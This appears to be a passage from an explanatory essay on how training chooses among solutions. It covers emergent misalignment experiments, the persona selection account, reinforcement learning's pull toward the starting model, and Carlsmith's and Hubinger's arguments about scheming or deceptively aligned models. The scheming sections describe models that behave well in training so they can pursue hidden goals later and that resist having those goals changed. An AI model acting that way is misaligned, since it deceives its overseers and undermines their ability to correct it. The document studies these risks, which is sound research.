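where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that two models give to an answer x. The divergence is zero if the models agree on every probability. If the first model gives two answers 50% each and the second gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51.

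### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already had safety training and fine-tuned them to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it.

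The training examples fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". To find out why models learn the broad rule, Soligo and colleagues first had to produce a model that had learned a narrow one. They worked with bad medical advice, which causes the same problem, and a chat model with 14 billion parameters. Their post on the experiments, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, gives these results:

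| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changing answers in other fields | Up to 65% | 0% |

Diluting the bad advice with other examples failed because the broad and narrow effects disappeared together. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up a sixth of the examples. The penalty worked by adding to the training loss a large multiple of the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on questions from other fields.

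A weaker penalty produced models that only looked narrow. When the researchers scaled up the parameter changes from fine-tuning, broad misalignment appeared. The models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to affect their answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling revealed no broad misalignment, and the researchers used these models for their comparison.

They repeated the comparison with three ways of modifying a middle layer of the model. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two were low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep a weight matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, AB, so training adjusts relatively few parameters.

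### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues call a solution efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change in the parameters. To measure efficiency, they scaled each learned change by a range of factors and computed the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

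For stability, they mixed noise into the learned change. If x is the change and y is random noise at right angles to it, the altered version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

When the noise has the same length as x, the total length stays constant. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ keeps 80% of the original change and gains noise 60% as long as the original. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions than for the general ones.

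The researchers also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models became broadly misaligned. When the researchers added the penalty to a model that had learned the general solution, it eventually learned the narrow one.

For a given size of change, the general solution also had more effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text. Soligo and colleagues think this suggests that pretraining had made the concept of misalignment important to the model. In slides for a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they had not tested whether the measures predict how other models will generalise, and that they had done no pretraining experiments.

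### Whether accessibility beat score

The general solution, broad misalignment, had the lower training loss. The result is therefore not an example of an accessible solution beating a better-scoring one, although the paper's title suggests that models become broadly misaligned because this is easy to learn. Similarly, a chemist cannot detect kinetic control when the fastest-forming product is also the most stable.

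The measurements mostly concern stability in the chemical sense, since lower loss and greater tolerance of noise both suggest a lower free energy. The size of the parameter change is harder to classify, because a small change is quicker to make but also incurs a smaller weight decay penalty. None of the three directly measures how fast a model learns each solution.

Removing and adding the penalty is the more informative test. Training moved the model from the narrow solution to the general one when the penalty was absent, and in the other direction when it was present. The solution it reached depended on the objective, and the model eventually left either solution once the other had the lower total. Similarly, in "ungrokking", networks switched from a general method to memorising once memorising scored better.

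It is still surprising that a model trained only on medical questions scores worse for restricting its bad advice to medicine, because a perfect narrow model would answer those questions exactly as the general model does. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model is imperfect because it has to classify a question as medical before giving bad advice, and its score gets much worse when it misclassifies one.

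The reason is the shape of cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the model assigns probability p to an answer. Suppose the general model assigns every bad answer in the training data a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.22. The narrow model assigns 90% to each bad answer for 95 out of 100 questions, but it treats the other five questions as non-medical and assigns their bad answers only 1%. Its average probability is higher, at about 86%, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.33, mostly because of the five misclassified questions.

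A commenter objected that language models are good at recognising medical questions and could answer "yes" when in doubt. Another replied that the condition need not fail outright. Someone who asks about a pain in the jaw may have a medical problem or a dental one, so a narrow model has to hedge, while the general model can be confident either way. If so, a narrow model should give less probability to bad advice when a question is less clearly medical. Researchers could test this hypothesis in the existing models.

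Another version of the argument is based on speed. A rule with a condition works badly while the condition is only partly learned, and at that stage it scores worse than a rule without one. Training would then favour the unconditional rule early on, even if both rules scored equally well once fully learned. If this version is right, a larger adapter and longer training should narrow the gap in loss.

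Another commenter pointed out that adding a term to the objective tends to raise the loss on the original data. The narrow solution in the comparison came from balancing that loss against the penalty, so a narrow solution with a lower loss might exist. This weakens the comparison of losses more than the reversion test, because after the penalty was removed, training could have improved the narrow solution but moved to the general one instead.

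The dilution experiment may come closer to a case where training selects a more accessible solution over a higher-scoring one. Five sixths of the examples were good advice in other fields, so a model that gives bad advice everywhere should do worse in training than one that gives it only on medical questions. Yet the model became broadly misaligned. It may have given good advice in the other fields and misbehaved only on the open-ended test questions, in which case the two solutions did equally well in training. Or it may have given bad advice where training penalised it, which could be a trap. The models' training losses would help distinguish these possibilities, and the same researcher proposed to look at them.

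Training also produced the narrow solution when there was very little data. With a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, repeated training on about four examples produced narrow misalignment, though five sometimes produced the broad kind. With a rank-32 adapter, the number was between 15 and 25. This resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, below which memorising is more efficient than learning a rule. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so they may have learned something other than the narrow or broad solution.

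### Changing the learning schedule

If broad misalignment arose because training settled too quickly on an accessible solution, varying the temperature during training might sometimes produce a better outcome. To the extent that the learning rate acts as a temperature, a cyclic schedule repeatedly heats and cools the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted at a high value or rose and fell in cycles.

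*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for pairs of runs in which one had both the lower training loss and the better alignment score on general questions. Such a pair would suggest that training had found an alternative solution, as good on the financial data but less harmful elsewhere. According to the abstract, none of the 29 schedules tested produced one.

The better a run fitted the risky advice, the worse it tended to behave in general. On a test of 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84. Some runs went against this pattern, with better alignment scores than runs with higher loss. On a test of 24 questions, some of these differences reached 16 or 17 points on a 100-point scale, but on the larger test the largest was about 2 points, so most of the apparent exceptions were noise.

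This result agrees with Soligo's finding that the narrow solution has a higher loss. If it does, lowering the loss further should not lead to it under any schedule. But the result covers one model, one dataset and runs of about 300 steps. Schedules with the same peak learning rate often gave nearly identical loss curves, so they may not have changed training enough to reach a different solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in one minimum, or in several minima that all cause broad misalignment.

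They also found that the starting model partly determines which questions get harmful answers. The model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards. The harmfulness scores also correlated weakly, at about 0.3, with those of the pretrained model, which had received no safety training. Fine-tuning may therefore cause some of the misalignment by weakening the safety training and exposing the model's earlier behaviour.

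### How much depends on the data

Details of the training examples that have nothing to do with harm may affect which solution is most accessible. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped significantly when the examples kept the same content but changed format from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also disputes how general the "general" solution is. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets learned nearly the same internal direction, with a similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Removing one model's direction from another made the second behave better. The paper repeated this test with another model, Olmo-3.1-32B. Removing the direction learned from insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse, although removing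 its own direction helped. There may be several broad solutions, and which one is most accessible may depend on the training data.

Response length had a similar influence in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). A few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, which suggested that its original behaviour was much more stable, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the data changed. This is evidence against either behaviour being very hard to train away, and it shows that an apparent difference in stability can come from an accident of the dataset.

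Longer training can also undo a constraint that seemed to work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises changes in selected internal features linked to misalignment. The method worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. A solution that survives a short run under a constraint may be only metastable.

### Selecting a character

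In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for why bad medical advice, insecure code and a wish to rule the world lie close together in a language model. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. In their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

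One can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question. People who insert security flaws into code without being asked are more often malicious than careful, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious. The same reasoning explains why a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have done.

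The strictest version of this view treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating over characters. Suppose that, before training, the model assigns a probability of 1% to an Assistant who is malicious in general, 0.01% to one who is malicious only when coding, and nearly all the rest to a careful one. Both malicious characters would write a given piece of insecure code with probability 0.5, and the careful one with probability 0.01. After three such examples, the probabilities are about 99% for the generally malicious character, 1% for the narrowly malicious one, and almost zero for the careful one. Further examples leave the ratio between the malicious characters at 100 to 1 because both predict the data equally well.

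In this example, the training data rule out the careful character, and the starting model determines which of the other two is learned. Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes somewhat too far, but it shows what their account adds. Soligo's experiments compare solutions by how well they fit the fine-tuning data, whereas the persona account appeals to how common each kind of character was in the pretraining text.

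Some of the best evidence comes from inside the models. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and the researchers could increase or suppress misaligned behaviour by strengthening or weakening it. Fine-tuning had apparently drawn on a character type already in the model. Other researchers found that models have a direction separating the Assistant from other characters even before any assistant training, when it represents helpful, professional people. The account also explains why training on insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the prompts explicitly ask for such code, since writing it is then no sign of bad character.

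Marks and colleagues give two reasons why training would reuse a character instead of building a new kind of agent. Existing characters provide a simple and effective way to fit the training data, which is partly a claim about score. They also think deep learning tends to adapt existing mechanisms, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This second claim is about accessibility. To separate the two claims, researchers would need a task that no existing character can do well, and then check whether training builds something better or reuses the nearest character. Marks and colleagues suggest that control of unfamiliar physical systems might be such a task.

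They are unsure how complete their account is. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch develop goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, so reinforcement learning can in principle produce it in a language model too. A model might also learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, even though none of the characters has that goal. Familiar concepts may be overrepresented in the evidence from internal features because researchers recognise them more easily.

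One experiment shows that later training can change more than the Assistant's own answers. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. When asked to continue the message, the model wrote that the coin came up heads, which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time, and tails 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected text in which the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the extreme view that a trained assistant model still only predicts text. They don't think it does much to settle how complete their account is, because a model that only simulates characters might also show the Assistant's traits in everything it writes.

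### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from answers someone else wrote, while in on-policy reinforcement learning it learns from its own latest answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that this difference affects which of several equally good solutions a model learns.

They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the same level of success on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised learning lost many of theirs.

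Suppose a model answers a question with correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Always answering A, always answering B, or mixing the two would earn full reward. If training keeps the model's correct answers and discards the wrong ones, the model ends up answering A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. The KL divergence of this policy from the original is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Always answering A gives 1.20, and always answering B gives 2.30. Training on a supervised dataset that happened to contain only B would therefore move the model much further from the original policy.

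Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to whichever fully rewarded policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof assumes that any blend of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks.

The researchers tested the idea on a small network that had to label each even digit with any even number and each odd digit with any odd number, so many different labellings were perfect. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, classifying pictures of clothing, compared with 71% for the language models. The researchers could also calculate the perfect labelling nearest to the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting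 depended on the solution the network reached rather than the algorithm used to train it.

Other experiments suggest a weaker link between distance and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but measured a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the old model on a new task protects performance on earlier tasks only if the data for the new and earlier tasks are similar enough. A model can stay close to its starting point on the questions it trains on while moving far from it on others.

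In emergent misalignment, which solution is nearer depends on the measure. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution needed a smaller change in the parameters than the narrow one, but its KL divergence from the original chat model was about twice as large, even on medical questions. Supervised fine-tuning produced the general solution, the one nearer in parameters. If on-policy reinforcement learning favours the solution whose answers are closer to the original model's, it might be less prone to learn the general one from the same medical task. Neither group compared the two methods on such data, and the theorem does not determine what a model does on questions outside its training.

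### Behaviour the starting model never shows

A method that trains a model on its own answers can reward only what the model produces. For example, a common form of reinforcement learning generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If all the answers fail, every score equals the average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the reward then provides no gradient, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems.

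This creates a barrier that does not depend on the shape of the loss around the model. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about one in every 13 groups of eight answers contains a success. At 0.01%, about one in every 1,250 groups does. The better solution may earn far more reward, but the extra reward has no effect on training until the model finds that solution by chance.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how strict this limit is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With k attempts, a problem that the model solves with probability p counts as solved with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem it solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as solved with 256 attempts. This measure shows which solutions a model can reach, even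 if it rarely does.

Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The starting models were already likely to produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Training had made some solutions more frequent and lost others. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the starting model may limit what training can discover.

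A controlled experiment by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gives stronger evidence that the limit can leave models with a worse score. They invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers and two kinds of problem. In one, the model calculates a result from a starting number, and in the other it recovers the starting number from the result. Working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second. They taught a small model one method or both, then used the same rewards on longer problems:

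| Methods taught beforehand | Accuracy before reinforcement learning (2–5 steps) | Accuracy after it (6–9 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | About 80% | At least 95% |

All the models began with similar accuracy and had the same architecture and reward. The models that knew both methods quickly learned which one to use. The others levelled off and made essentially no progress on problems that didn't suit their method. This comes close to the definition of a trap, because they could have represented the better policy that the models with both methods learned. However, the objective also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Switching to an unfamiliar method would have increased that penalty, though this alone seems unlikely to account for so large a loss of reward.

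Cai and colleagues found that a few worked solutions can help a model past the barrier. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions acted much like the trace of Form II that was enough to seed crystals in dissolved ritonavir. But the method also selected training problems by difficulty, so the teacher's solutions may not explain the whole gain.

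Others argue that reinforcement learning can produce new behaviour without a teacher. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining skills they already have. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using an artificial setting where they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw their models get better at chaining steps, but they count this as improving an old strategy. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a new combination of familiar steps is a new behaviour.

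Combining steps affects how accessible a solution is, whatever it is called. If a model performs each of five steps correctly 10% of the time, it completes all five once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training on easier problems first raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes all five 59% of the time. Training can therefore reach a solution that was inaccessible at the start by first finding intermediate solutions that earn reward themselves. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems models could solve, so the limits that Yue and colleagues measured may not hold for larger runs.

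These experiments concern methods of reasoning, which succeed or fail on the problems the model is given. Goals are harder to rule out this way. When two goals call for the same answers in training, rewarding those answers can strengthen both, even if the behaviour that would distinguish them has never appeared.

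## Arguing from accessibility to misaligned and deceptive goals

Researchers can move the coin to find out whether an agent ignores it. A model that understood it was in training would be harder to catch, because it could behave well during training so that it could pursue some other goal later. This is called deceptive alignment, or scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines schemers as models that aim for high reward in training as part of a strategy for gaining power for themselves or other AIs. Carlsmith considers a goal-directed model that is aware of its situation, somewhat more capable than humans, and trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks. He estimates a probability of about 25% that such a model would be performing well in substantial part because it was scheming.

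A skilled schemer and a model with the intended goal could behave alike throughout training and so earn the same reward. In that case, the reward cannot determine which one training produces. Any prediction has to rest on how easily training reaches each one, or on other properties such as simplicity.

### Deception as the easiest next step

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that training will tend to produce deceptive models whether or not it is path-dependent. He assumes that training is varied enough to expose every faulty proxy, so a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. Three kinds of model could then earn full reward. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that goal: it aims at whatever the developers want and uses its knowledge of the world to work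 out what that is. A deceptively aligned model wants something else and does what the developers want to get through training.

If early training has lasting effects, Hubinger expects the model to start with proxies, such as running to the right. A rough proxy already works in most situations, so refining it soon brings diminishing returns, while learning more about the world keeps improving performance. The model therefore learns how the training process works before its proxies become accurate. By then it has learned more about what the developers want than its goals use, and training can raise the reward by connecting this knowledge to its actions.

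A pointer would make the connection, but many pointers are slightly wrong. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it may follow a human instead. A model might learn to follow whatever one particular person says or a certain computer records. Training would have to correct each of these mistakes.

Hubinger thinks it is easier for training to lengthen the time over which the model cares about its existing proxy than to give it an accurate pointer to what the developers want. Suppose a model wants gold coins forever and knows that training will change it if it misbehaves. It then has a reason, for now, to do exactly what the developers want, and it will use everything it knows about their wishes to do so. It gets high reward without an accurate pointer.

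The experiments with agents support the claim that proxies come first. The mouse in the grid world usually learned to seek the corner before it learned to seek cheese. But in most runs it then switched to seeking the cheese without understanding training, so improving a proxy is not always slow. Hubinger accepts this for simple intended goals and limits his argument to complex ones. None of these experiments tests his central claim that extending a goal in time is an easier change than building an accurate pointer.

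### Deception as the simplest solution

If training is not path-dependent, different runs end at the same kind of solution, and Hubinger compares the solutions themselves. All three kinds of model need similar knowledge and planning ability, so he looks for the difference in their goals:

| Kind of model | Change needed if the path matters | Goal the parameters must specify | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
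| Internally aligned | Perfect the proxies before the model understands training | The whole intended goal | None |
| Corrigibly aligned | Build an accurate pointer | The simplest reference that always picks out the intended goal | A little |
| Deceptively aligned | Extend an existing proxy into the future | The simplest long-term goal | Working out that good behaviour serves its own goal |

As the intended goal becomes more complicated, the aligned models need longer descriptions but the deceptive model does not. A preference for simplicity therefore favours deception, while a preference for speed disfavours it because the deceptive model has to do extra reasoning.

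Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed. He points out that developers build larger models to give them more computation, and that translation networks just large enough to fit their training data generalised worst. But network size is a loose measure of reasoning time, and a smaller network also has fewer parameters to describe, so this evidence does not clearly separate the effect of speed from that of simplicity.

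Carlsmith doubts that schemers gain much from having simpler goals. A schemer still has to represent honesty, human values and reward in detail in order to behave well, so it saves only the information needed to specify which concept to pursue. For example, choosing one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits. If the intended goal were a single concept that the model already had, a schemer could save at most those 20 bits. For a Bayesian learner, this would raise the schemer's prior probability by a factor of about a million. But over 100,000 training examples, an average loss only 0.00014 higher would cancel that advantage. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning scheming requires hurts a schemer substantially more than a simpler goal helps it. The simpler goal would help more if the intended goal combined many concepts.

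Hubinger's two cases correspond to kinetic and thermodynamic control, and he leans slightly towards the thermodynamic one. The evidence he cites does not settle which one applies. He uses grokking to argue that the path matters little, but in the best-understood cases weight decay made the general solution score better. He also cites the match between trained and randomly sampled networks, but researchers stopped those runs as soon as the networks fitted the data. As evidence that the path does matter, he cites BERT models that generalised differently, but their strategies may have scored equally well.

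The mouse experiments measured the complexity of a whole policy. Hubinger's argument is about the complexity of a goal apart from the knowledge and planning around it, and none of the experiments described so far measured that.

### The nearest goal that earns full reward

Carlsmith restates the argument from the path of training in a form that is easier to examine:

1. When the model comes to understand its situation, it is pursuing a goal that earns less than the maximum reward.
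2. It now knows enough to do well in training deliberately, if it has a reason to.
3. The easiest way for training to give it maximum reward is to make it a schemer.
4. Training therefore makes it a schemer.

"Easiest" here means roughly the direction where reward rises most steeply. Most of the dispute is about why a schemer should be easier to reach than a model with some other fully rewarded goal.

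One reason training might produce a schemer is that so many goals would motivate scheming that one of them is probably close by. Carlsmith compares this to living within ten miles of 100 Chinese restaurants and 10 Mexican ones. If the locations are independent, the nearest restaurant is Chinese with a probability of about 91%. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, their number hardly affects which restaurant is nearest. Schemers' goals may be clustered in this way, because a model that cares only about the current episode (the period over which training pushes it to earn reward) would have to start caring about what happens afterwards before it could have any of them.

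Carlsmith's main objection is that gradient descent moves in small steps, and each step has to increase the reward. Suppose a model wants gold objects, but the developers reward only gold coins. Behaving as they want means giving up 2 objects now for an expected 100 later. If the model gives future objects a weight w, good behaviour is worth 100w − 2 to it. A model that always takes the better option changes its behaviour only when w passes 0.02, so an increase that leaves w below 0.02 doesn't raise the reward, and training doesn't favour it.

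If the model chooses at random with a preference for better options, small increases in w can raise its reward. Under the usual formula for such choices, the probability of good behaviour is 12% when w is 0, 27% when it is 0.01 and 50% when it is 0.02. But this happens only if the model already takes the later consequences into account. If training must also build the reasoning that connects good behaviour now with gold later, the early steps may bring no reward. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection, though he does not rule out a gradual route.

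He also argues that the intended goal may be closer to the model's current goal than a schemer's goal is, because earlier training rewarded the model for something close to what the developers wanted. If the model has learned to collect round gold objects, switching to gold coins may be as easy as coming to want round gold objects for ever. Other goals could also earn full reward. A model that likes gold but sometimes gives it up to satisfy its curiosity might lose the curiosity.

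This objection is stronger if goals are not separate from the rest of a model's cognition. A model may consist of many habits, impulses and patterns of attention, all shaped by training on short episodes. Redirecting these towards a slightly different goal within the episode seems easier than reorganising them around a long-term one.

The mouse experiments bear on the requirement that small steps toward a goal must earn reward. When Elliott and colleagues removed a few training levels in which a small departure from the old policy seemed to earn reward, fewer runs reached cheese-seeking. A better goal can therefore be hard to reach without suitable intermediate steps. In language models, fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment more easily than it produced a rule limited to medicine. Like that narrower rule, a schemer needs a condition, since it has to judge when it is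 safe to stop behaving well, and the need for such judgements might make it harder to reach. But no experiment here started with a model that understood its situation and measured how far it was from a schemer and from an honest model.

Training might also produce a long-term goal for other reasons, and the model might start scheming once it understood its situation. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, especially if developers train models on long, ambitious projects. He thinks the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that such a goal would arise, because developers can penalise it before the model is aware enough to hide it. But they may not know when the model reaches that point, and a model trained on large amounts of text may already be close to understanding its situation.

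These arguments assume that the order in which training builds goals has a lasting effect. The order won't matter if the final model's properties have enough influence on what training selects. Carlsmith describes how training might first produce a schemer and then gradually turn it into a model that seeks reward directly, because such a model doesn't need the schemer's extra reasoning. A strong preference for simple goals could instead turn a reward-seeking model into a schemer. Either change would resemble the slow shift in the mixture of HBr products when it is warmed.

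### Whether a schemer's goal stops changing

Hubinger expects a schemer's goal to become fixed. Once the model behaves well in order to get something later, it earns the same reward whether it wants gold coins or stamps, so the reward creates no pressure to change the goal. He calls this a misaligned equilibrium. Carlsmith has several doubts about the claim that the goal stops changing, which he calls the crystallisation hypothesis.

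He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts his brain to reinforce whatever he did when he stacked better than expected. Even if the altruist tries his best from the start, he may come to love well-stacked bricks and lose some of his altruism, because the machine changes his motives along with his skills. The crystallisation hypothesis is most plausible if a model's goal is cleanly separate from the abilities it uses to pursue that goal.

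Katja Grace pointed out another difficulty to Carlsmith. If every long-term goal earns full reward, nothing keeps the model's goal from changing. Training could shift it from making paperclips to making staples, for example because weight decay favours the change.

A goal surrounded by equally rewarded goals has no barrier around it, unlike a metastable crystal, whose energy rises in every direction. It is more like a network that drifts along a valley in the loss after fitting its data. There might still be a barrier around the whole set of goals that motivate scheming, in which case the model would remain a schemer while its goals kept changing. Scheming would be metastable if a scheming model received less reward than some other model would, but every small change towards that better-scoring model first lowered the reward further.

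Unlike a crystal, a schemer may also respond to what it expects to happen. If it knows that training will replace its goal anyway, it has less reason to protect that goal by behaving well. Carlsmith suspects that a model that wanted paperclips would not scheme to protect that goal if it knew training would make it want staples instead. It might tolerate a smaller change, such as coming to want only blue paperclips. A model could in theory create a barrier to such changes on purpose by performing badly whenever its goal changed, but he thinks this would be hard for any model not far beyond human ability.

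Brown and Young's maze agents show that an old goal can survive when later training does not penalise it. The mouse's network kept changing long after its behaviour had settled, which shows that good performance does not stop internal change. But neither the maze agents nor the mouse knew they were in training, so neither experiment tests whether a model can preserve a goal by behaving well.

### Counting the possible goals

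Much of the concern about schemers depends on how many goals they could have. In Carlsmith's counting argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more kinds of schemer than non-schemer, so without other information we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which we should give this possibility substantial weight because there are many ways it could happen.

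Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. It generalised even though nearly all the functions that answer those 992 correctly get most of the others wrong.

Belrose and Pope also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Networks can represent such solutions, which often lie close to the ones ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also reject the assumption that a model has a goal, separate from its behaviour, that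 training could set almost at random.

Hubinger replied that the right things to count are the programs or parameter settings that implement each function, rather than the functions themselves. This is the volume explanation of simplicity bias, which correctly predicts that networks usually generalise. Steven Byrnes argued in a later comment that the case for schemers still holds after this correction, because "pursue some goal", with the goal left to chance, is a short specification, and a capable schemer with nearly any goal would give the right answers in training.

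Another commenter, Davis, pointed out that moving the coin in a few levels largely fixed the problem in the coin game, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes responds to this kind of evidence by saying that the agents in the game were far from capable of scheming. Most goals would have earned them less reward, so the experiment does not test the case where nearly every goal earns the same reward.

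*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle from geometry to show why the method of counting matters. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's sides depends on how the chord is chosen:

| What is chosen at random | Probability |
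|---|---|
| The chord's two endpoints | 1/3 |
| A point along a radius, with the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, anywhere in the circle | 1/4 |

A "random goal" is just as ambiguous until we specify the process that produces it. The essay's author still treats counting as some evidence, but gives it less weight the less it resembles actual training.

Counting the parameter settings that produce schemers would measure something relevant to training, but nobody in this debate has done it. The count would give only the schemers' volume in parameter space. We would also need to know whether training could reach them, because training may be unable to reach the most common solutions, as in the binary perceptron.

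### When the intended goal scores best and still loses

The arguments so far mostly concern goals that could earn the same reward. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn that training could prefer a misaligned solution even if the intended one scores strictly better. In their example, developers describe good behaviour in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, so that the intended behaviour is the only optimum. Training might still prefer a rule of thumb that works in most cases, because such a rule could be much simpler.

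Their warning rests on the free-energy formula of singular learning theory, which favours the simpler solution below the critical sample size n*. Suppose the rule of thumb fails on one example in 10,000, each failure adds 2 to the loss, and the rule's local learning coefficient is 50 lower than that of the intended solution. Its average loss is then 0.0002 higher, which makes n* about 3.8 million examples, of which about 380 expose the mistake. If failures are ten times as common, n* falls to about 317,000, of which about 317 expose it. The number of examples that expose the mistake therefore matters much more than the total amount of data. Real networks may not follow the formula closely enough for these figures to be reliable.

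This is selection by stability, because the rule of thumb is favoured at equilibrium without any barrier. Unlike a tie, it can be remedied, because enough examples of the right kind will eventually favour the intended solution. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that developers often compress a finished model to run it on smaller devices, giving up some accuracy for lower complexity. This could make the problem worse.

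They cite a 2025 study by Liam Carroll and colleagues as evidence that the effect also occurs under gradient descent. In the study, transformers learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input. During training, the models first approached a simple general solution, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. The simpler solution was the one that generalised in this case, so a preference for simplicity can also help developers.

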